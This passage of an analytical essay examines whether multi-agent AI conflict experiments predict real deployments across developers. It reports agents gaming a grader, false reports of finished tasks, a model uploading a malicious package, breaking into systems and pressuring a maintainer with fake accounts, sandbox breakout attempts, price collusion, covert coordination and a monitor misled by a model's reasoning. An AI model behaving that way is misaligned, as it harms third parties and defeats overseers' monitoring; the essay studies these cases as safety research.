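In the mixed town, the two Claude agents told no confirmed lies. All four flags against them concerned open offers to pay for votes, which Akkil and colleagues treat as a different kind of misconduct. Gemini agents told ten of the 12 confirmed lies, though the appendix also attributes three to Grok agents, which would make the total 13. Two Claude agents in one run are too few to show whether bad neighbours corrupted Claude, as Kade's thefts might suggest, or made it more honest, as the absence of lies might suggest.

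### Whether neighbours change an agent's conduct

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's alignment, or how well its conduct fits the rules and intentions people set for it, depends partly on the norms of the population around it. They call the resulting change in conduct "normative drift". The announcement goes further, suggesting that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

An agent's conduct can change without any learning. An agent that steals only if someone has burned down its home will look harmless in a peaceful town and steal after an arsonist burns its home down, though its disposition is the same in both cases. Kade's behaviour fits this description well, since it acted only against Flora, which had wronged it, and didn't start robbing bystanders or setting fires. An agent that had adopted Flora's norms would probably have done both.

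The Claude agents also continued many peaceful activities. On the twelfth day, Lovely published an analysis of 2,110 logged actions. It built on earlier papers in the town, including one by Kade, and made four predictions to check later. Lovely also placed 47 bricks in a monument to agents that had died.

The Grok agents are better evidence that neighbours affect behaviour. In the all-Grok town, agents hit back when punched, and feuds spread quickly. In the mixed town, each Grok agent had only two other Grok agents to feud with. But retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because the Grok agents there faced the same fires as Kade and rarely struck back at anyone.

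Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's restraint to a "low-violation majority" around it, but elsewhere they describe the Claude pair as living among a "high-violation majority". The first description fits better, since eight of the ten agents committed few violations or none.

Roles may also explain part of the fall. In the all-Grok town, the conflict mediator and the resource strategist were prominent in the early violence. In the mixed town, Gemini held both of those roles, while Grok played the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Comparing the average of the ten agents in the all-Grok town with the three Grok agents in the mixed town therefore mixes the effect of the neighbours with the effect of the roles.

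The same problem affects Claude. In one of its two roles, Lovely, the agent is instructed to be the city's memory and conscience, so Lovely's clean record is no surprise. Akkil and colleagues respond that violation rates depend on the model rather than the role, since Kade's rate was 0.07 per cent when Claude played the role in the mixed town and 3.6 per cent when Grok played it in Grok's town. But Kade's neighbours also differed between the two towns, so the comparison can't isolate the model's effect.

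A better experiment would run many mixed towns and rotate the models through the roles. It could also place a scripted arsonist in a town where all the other agents run on Claude. If they retaliated as Kade did, the provocation would be enough to explain Kade's thefts, regardless of which company had built the neighbour. To test for learning, the researchers could move Kade back to a peaceful town with its memories intact and see whether it kept stealing.

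The paper suggests that crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because the behaviour reached saturation or the agents developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that fewer agents were left to commit crimes. According to the announcement by Akkil and colleagues, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, including Mira, the second most frequent offender, which cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

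Akkil and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They ran each town several times and found the same broad pattern, but they report figures from only one run of each. They describe their observations as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models. They chose cheaper models to save money, and warn that flagship models might behave differently. Newer models from the same companies have since overtaken all four. They used a variant of Grok that doesn't reason before it acts, which could have contributed to its quick retaliation.

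Emergence also has a commercial interest in the subject. It builds autonomous agents for companies, according to the business publication Verdict, and the announcement ends by calling for formally verified safety systems. This doesn't make the data wrong, but it is a reason to rely more on the logs and tables than on the announcement's broader conclusions.

A second series of towns, which Emergence reported in September 2026, gives clearer evidence that agents learn from one another. Agents in one town began to call independent reviewers "cold hands", and others adopted the phrase until nobody explained it any more. The researchers had not asked for or rewarded such expressions. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, Baronchelli (2026), who has studied the spread of conventions for twenty years, finds it exciting that conventions emerge in this way but is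 concerned about what they could help a group do.

The extent of the private language depended on the model. According to TIC's en la Web's *Lo que Emergence World 2 enseña sobre agentes de IA* (2026), human observers couldn't understand up to about 55 per cent of the messages in Gemini's town, compared with less than 5 per cent in Qwen's and Mistral's towns. Even the tendency to pick up habits from neighbours may therefore come partly from training.

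Misconduct can spread in a similar way. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open maths problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure. Nobody had provoked them as Flora provoked Kade, so this is a better example of agents copying their neighbours' misconduct than anything in the mixed town.

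## Whether the results carry over to real deployments across developers

Suppose a clinic's agent and an insurer's agent run on different companies' models and negotiate over patient records. The clinic has told its agent to put privacy first, and the insurer wants complete records. Hardly any experiments have studied an encounter like this directly, so anyone predicting the outcome has to reason from experiments that differ from it in several ways.

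### Three uses of an experiment

An experiment can show that something can happen, compare two conditions, or estimate how often something will happen. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* between what could happen and what one can measure about its likelihood and impact.

The step from a conflict experiment to a cross-developer deployment can rest on up to six premises:

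1. The agents held the values that the researchers assigned.
2. A value in a prompt steers conduct as a trained one does.
3. The result does not come from the agents sharing one model.
4. Agents behave in a test as they do in earnest.
5. The test offers the channels and limits of real use, such as identity, reputation, permissions, law and a human to ask.
6. The result survives the next generation of models.

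| Use | Example | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Showing that something can happen | An agent can lock a rival out | Premise 1 if the claim is about values, and at least one real setting that resembles the test where it matters |
| Comparing conditions | Agents that keep notes agree more often | Premise 1 in both conditions, and the others only where a failure would affect one condition more than the other |
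| Estimating how often | Three in 100 such negotiations end in sabotage | All six premises, and the frequency of such conflicts in real use |

Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than absolute rates because some errors affect both conditions and cancel out. Suppose agents would sabotage each other in 40 per cent of real conflicts without a message board and in 20 per cent with one. If they recognise the experiment as a test and sabotage each other half as often, the measured rates fall to 20 and 10 per cent, and the message board still looks useful. But if only the version without the board looks artificial, both measured rates are 20 per cent and the board's benefit doesn't show up in the results.

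Estimating how often sabotage would occur in real deployments also requires knowing how often conflicts arise there, which no conflict experiment measures. If 30 per cent of conflicts end in sabotage and one negotiation in 1,000 involves a conflict, sabotage will occur in three negotiations out of 10,000. If one in 20 involves a conflict, it will occur in 150 out of 10,000.

### Prompted values and trained values

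Agents often don't hold the values they are assigned. In the cultural simulation, more than half the personas didn't match theirs even at the start. An experiment with such agents could still predict how a company's agent will behave, since the company's instructions may fail in the same way, but only if it tested the company's own model and instructions. If the clinic's agent ignores its instruction to protect privacy, for example, it will give way to the insurer as quickly as its copies did in the laboratory. Most experiments used invented biographies instead.

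An agent that accepts an assigned role may still play it badly. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the AI Village, where 27 agents on models from several developers share a group chat and work on long projects. In one project, any agent that rolled a one on a virtual die secretly became a saboteur for the day and had to slip a reference to an egg into the group's code. Some saboteurs gave themselves away in the chat. Others struggled to act as villains, which Kozobarich attributes to how strongly helpfulness had shaped them. An experiment that creates hostility by prompting may therefore understate what a model trained to be hostile would do.

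Whether prompted values behave like trained ones matters less when the real conflict also comes from prompts. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues use "values" for everything that shapes an agent's conduct, including the developer's training and the owner's instruction files. The clinic's preference for privacy comes from the instructions, so a prompted value is a fair model of it. The assumption that prompted values behave like trained ones is needed when the conflict comes from what two developers trained into their models. Researchers could test it by giving the same value to some agents through a prompt and to others through training, then checking which agents hold out longer against the same opponent.

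### Copies that act alike

In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could write about anything, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that could compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still hit similar failures.

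This similarity could make a conflict easier or harder to resolve. Two copies looking for a deal may both see the same option as obvious and settle immediately, but if they suspect an intruder, they may choose the same countermeasure and both escalate. Anthropic's agents could communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, yet they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

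Copies of the same model may also stop competing. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, each seeking its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board when they had no direct channel. A shared model may make it easier to guess a rival's next price, but any seller can copy a public listing, so the game doesn't show how much of the collusion came from the shared model.

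Anthropic itself raises the main objection to generalising from these cases, which is that agents in real use will have more varied backgrounds and presumably "won't all be Claudes". It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave more alike than people would. The clinic and the insurer may also buy from the same developer, in which case experiments with copies of one model would be the relevant ones. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report calls the resulting danger monoculture collapse, in which agents on similar models fail on the same inputs.

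If the two companies use agents from different developers, more runs of a single-model experiment won't help predict how those agents would treat each other. The 120 episodes that Anthropic ran with each model in the code-migration experiment narrow the margin of error only for how copies of that model treat each other.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing there is real, or better because it thinks someone is watching. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents relevant to the first possibility. Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their prompts they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

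In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database using credentials leaked by one of them. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

Anthropic then reran the model from points in the original record, editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

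Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed this. In reruns, it acted against the company's site about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference (67 per cent). A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the site without changing anything. A forceful note in the user's turn cut the rate to zero.

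These results weaken the excuse that an agent misbehaved only because it thought the situation was a game. Mythos 5 carried its conduct from a supposed simulation into the real world. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found something similar after a separate incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In that incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

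The researchers resumed the task in a simulation, from a summary of the model's earlier work. They edited the summary to include up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Once about four were included, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every run with all 16. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people, although for some of the six this mismatch depended on how the researchers worded the question.

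The simulated reruns share the weakness they are meant to investigate, because a model that concludes nothing around it is real is correct. Anthropic is cautious about its own replications for this reason. In every harmful run of its hacking scenario, the model had described the situation as fake in some way.

Models can also tell tests from real use fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity also distinguished test prompts from real ones in all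 six models it examined.

Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models as controllers of simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others. But the most obvious hazards may have made the model both more suspicious and more careful, which could explain the difference. In one episode, the model recognised a simulated test and considered refusing a dangerous pour, but went ahead because it guessed that it was expected to pour.

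*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether thoughts about being tested affect how models behave. Adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models acted covertly in some experiments, but had little effect on their answers in others. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the ability to recognise a test and the ability to act on that recognition vary independently. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

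In conflict experiments, bad conduct is stronger evidence than good conduct, because an agent that suspects it is being watched has a reason to make peace. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that it is in a simulation. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the experiments on the maintainer, but the researchers think this may partly reflect its awareness of being tested. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from these comparisons because it recognised the simulation too often.

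More realistic tests would help. UK AISI, where Järviniemi and colleagues work, has built a test environment that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. Conflict experiments could similarly place disputes within long stretches of ordinary work, without any sign that the disputes are the test.

### What real use has that a test lacks

People who negotiate usually have something to lose beyond the deal. According to Anthropic's August report, agents entering a market have no reputation, no court to appeal to and no colleague who remembers them. The agents in most conflict experiments also had no contract, and their work ended with the run.

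Companies in real deployments can contain conflict in ways that the experiments leave out. The clinic and the insurer can sue each other, limit what their agents may do, and stop doing business after a bad experience. But these restraints act on the companies, and they affect an agent only if someone builds them into its instructions or permissions. Real use also exposes agents to strangers who lie about who they are, which few conflict experiments do. Conflict could therefore be more or less common in real deployments than in the experiments.

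Letting agents ask a human may help less than it seems. In the AI Village, agents once spent a day looking for a document they had invented, and when people told them it didn't exist, they took the correction for gaslighting. In the egg game, agents voted out another agent that had suffered a technical fault, and they let the vote stand after an administrator explained the fault. When the agents work for two different companies, the clinic's manager and the insurer's manager may also give them opposite answers.

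Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, list four properties that a population of agents needs to count as a society. The agents must have their own objectives, be bound by shared rules, decide for themselves, and include enough members in lasting contact to produce patterns that no pair could. Lee and colleagues find that existing systems have only some of these properties. One large simulation had 10,000 agents but gave them cooperative objectives, while market experiments gave agents rival objectives but in small, constrained settings.

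A dispute between a clinic's agent and an insurer's agent involves only two agents, so a two-agent experiment can represent it as long as its rules match those of the real dispute. Larger simulations matter for questions about whole markets, such as whether thousands of insurers' agents would settle on the same demands.

### Results that expire with the model

Anthropic ran several generations of its models through two simulated scenarios after the incidents. One was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and the other contained tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of a restricted environment:

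| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempted to break out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The absolute figures are probably too high, because the program running each scenario actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. The differences between models are large and don't follow a steady trend. In the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 misbehaved far more than Opus 4.7, but its successors misbehaved less than it did, so testing only one of these models would have given a poor estimate of the next. Results also differ between developers on the same test. When UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, it found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations,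 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts can't be converted to rates without the number of runs per model.

A single training decision can change a result. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that taught it to accept failure when a legitimate obstacle blocked a task. It released the version without the exercises, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers it a mistake to have left them out. Anderson describes a case closer to conflict between agents. Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8.

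Old experiments can still be informative. When researchers reran the six-party negotiation game on other models, the success rates changed a great deal, but a greedy company still seemed to make agreement rarer. That effect probably persisted because it depends on the rules of the game. Results that depend on a model's tendencies, such as how often agents call a truce, need a new test with each release.

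### What live settings have shown

*Agents of Chaos* comes closer to real use than most experiments. Shapira and colleagues ran six agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and a computer's command line. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner, its own virtual machine, and access to email and the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers then tried to make the agents fail.

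Researchers documented eleven cases, including agents obeying people who didn't own them, leaking private information and reporting tasks as finished when they weren't. In one, a researcher asked a Kimi agent called Ash to keep a secret from Ash's owner and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, and it reset its local email client after the researcher approved this twice. It lost access to its mail and didn't properly check whether the secret was gone.

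The conflict of interests in this study was between two people who wanted different things from one agent. The researchers didn't give the agents opposed values, and they put the Kimi agents and the Claude agents on separate Discord servers, so the study can't show how the two models handle a dispute with each other. People also started most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely used the tools that would have let them work unprompted, and even Ash, which was told to act autonomously, kept asking for guidance. They acted much less independently than the Claude copies that fought over a server for hours.

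The experiments were designed to show that serious failures can occur in realistic conditions, rather than to estimate how often agents fail. One clear case is enough to show that such failures are possible.

In his review of recent incidents for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson covers three events:

- A group of OpenAI agents set up a hidden message board during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. One agent's reasoning gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue.
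- Copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs of the UK institute's tests.
- A hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to different Claude agents.

None of these incidents began with agents that held conflicting values, and each involved agents from a single developer. In the first two, agents cooperated when they should have worked independently, and in the third, people used cooperating agents to bypass safeguards. Of the outcomes in this field, the OpenAI agent's appeal to its peers most resembles deference. The incidents are good evidence that agents influence one another outside experiments, but they provide almost no evidence of how the clinic's agent and the insurer's would settle a dispute.

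Anderson also finds that developers do little multi-agent testing before release. Apart from some basic tests in the report on Opus 5, Vending Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in developers' published safety reports. The lack of recorded value conflicts may therefore be partly due to how little developers have tested for them.

### Why one company cannot run the test alone

If the clinic wants to test its agent against the insurer's before signing a contract, it can rent the insurer's underlying model and build a stand-in, but the stand-in will lack the insurer's instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The insurer has good reason to keep those private, since they may include the worst deal it would accept. The two developers have a similar problem. Each can inspect its own model in detail but can use its rival's only as a customer, and the rival may update that model at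 any time.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by who governs them. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. When agents interact across organisations, failures can arise between them that no single organisation's controls can address. Nearly all conflict experiments belong to the first and simplest category, because one research team writes every prompt and can stop every agent.

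A shared test would need an independent host that both companies trust. Each company would give the host the agent it actually deploys, with the model version fixed. It would also give the host its minimum terms, which the host would keep from the other company. The host could then tell a compromise from a capitulation, which neither company could do alone. The companies would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a good outcome, who may stop the test and who may publish the results. They would have to repeat the test after major updates.

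Each agent would need an identity that the other agent could verify, showing whom it represents. According to the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill include standards for agent identity and methods for evaluating several agents together.

The host should keep both agents' actions as well as their reasoning, because reasoning can mislead a judge. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify them as harmless. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when Anthropic hid the reasoning.

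The investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues is a partial precedent for a shared test. A few researchers at Anthropic and at the institute could read the full transcripts, and a larger group saw redacted versions. The institute also arranged to share the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. But these arrangements covered one developer's model, and a shared test would require two competitors to reveal their agents' behaviour to the same outsider.

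Even with a host, the companies could begin cautiously. In a 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing, which starts with simulations and gradually increases exposure to real harm. The clinic and the insurer might start with invented patients, then let the agents draft agreements that people must approve.

### Separating values from developers

If the clinic's agent and the insurer's agent fail to agree, the cause may be their opposed values, their different models, or both together. Lee and colleagues argue that experiments on agent societies need factors that researchers can adjust and isolate. A two-by-two design does this by crossing same or opposed values with same or different developers. Suppose researchers run the records dispute many times and count the negotiations that end without an acceptable deal. The figures here are invented:

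| | Same developer | Different developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same values | A: 5% | C: 15% |
| Opposed values | B: 30% | D: 60% |

Each comparison isolates something different:

- **B − A** is the effect of opposed values between agents from one developer, here 25 points.
- **C − A** is the effect of mixing developers when the agents want the same thing, here 10 points. It would include misunderstandings and differences in negotiating style.
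- **D − C** is the effect of opposed values between agents from different developers, here 45 points.
- **D − B** is the effect of mixing developers once the values conflict, here 30 points.

The most useful figure for judging whether existing experiments carry over combines all four cells:

$$(D-C)-(B-A)=45-25=20$$

If this figure were zero, opposed values would do the same damage in pairs from different developers as in pairs from the same developer, so single-developer experiments would measure that damage correctly. At 20 points, those experiments would underestimate the damage by nearly half.

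The answer depends on the scale. Opposed values multiply the odds of failure by about 8.1 in the same-developer column, and mixing developers multiplies them by about 3.4 in the same-values row. If the two effects multiply, the failure rate in D should be 59 per cent, almost exactly the 60 per cent in the table, so there is no extra effect on the odds scale. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results. Percentage points suit a company that wants to know how many negotiations will fail.

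The design also needs many runs. With 100 negotiations in each cell, the 20-point figure would have a margin of error of about 15 points. With 20 in each cell, a common number in this field, the margin would be about 35 points, too wide to distinguish the figure from zero.

For a fair comparison, the same-developer cells have to include pairs from each developer, or a difference between the two models will look like an effect of mixing them. In the cell with opposed values and different developers, each model should argue for privacy in half the runs. The researchers need to confirm in every cell that the agents express their assigned values. The same-developer pairs should be split into identical copies and different models from one company, because otherwise an effect of being copies could be mistaken for an effect of sharing a developer.

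Experimenters also need to measure, in every cell, whether agents recognize that they are being tested. Li and colleagues found that all six models in one of their experiments, regardless of developer, rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most lifelike. An agent may therefore find a negotiation more or less lifelike depending on which model its opponent runs on, and behave differently for that reason alone.

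Existing experiments cover parts of this table. The code-migration experiment resembles cell B, but it assigned opposed tasks rather than opposed values. Emergence World compared single-developer towns with a mixed one, but it assigned no opposed values, and one mixed town is too few for a reliable percentage. Cell D, which matches the clinic's negotiation with the insurer, has been tested least. Even an experiment that assigned values only through prompts would be informative there, because the clinic and the insurer will also use prompts to give their agents priorities.
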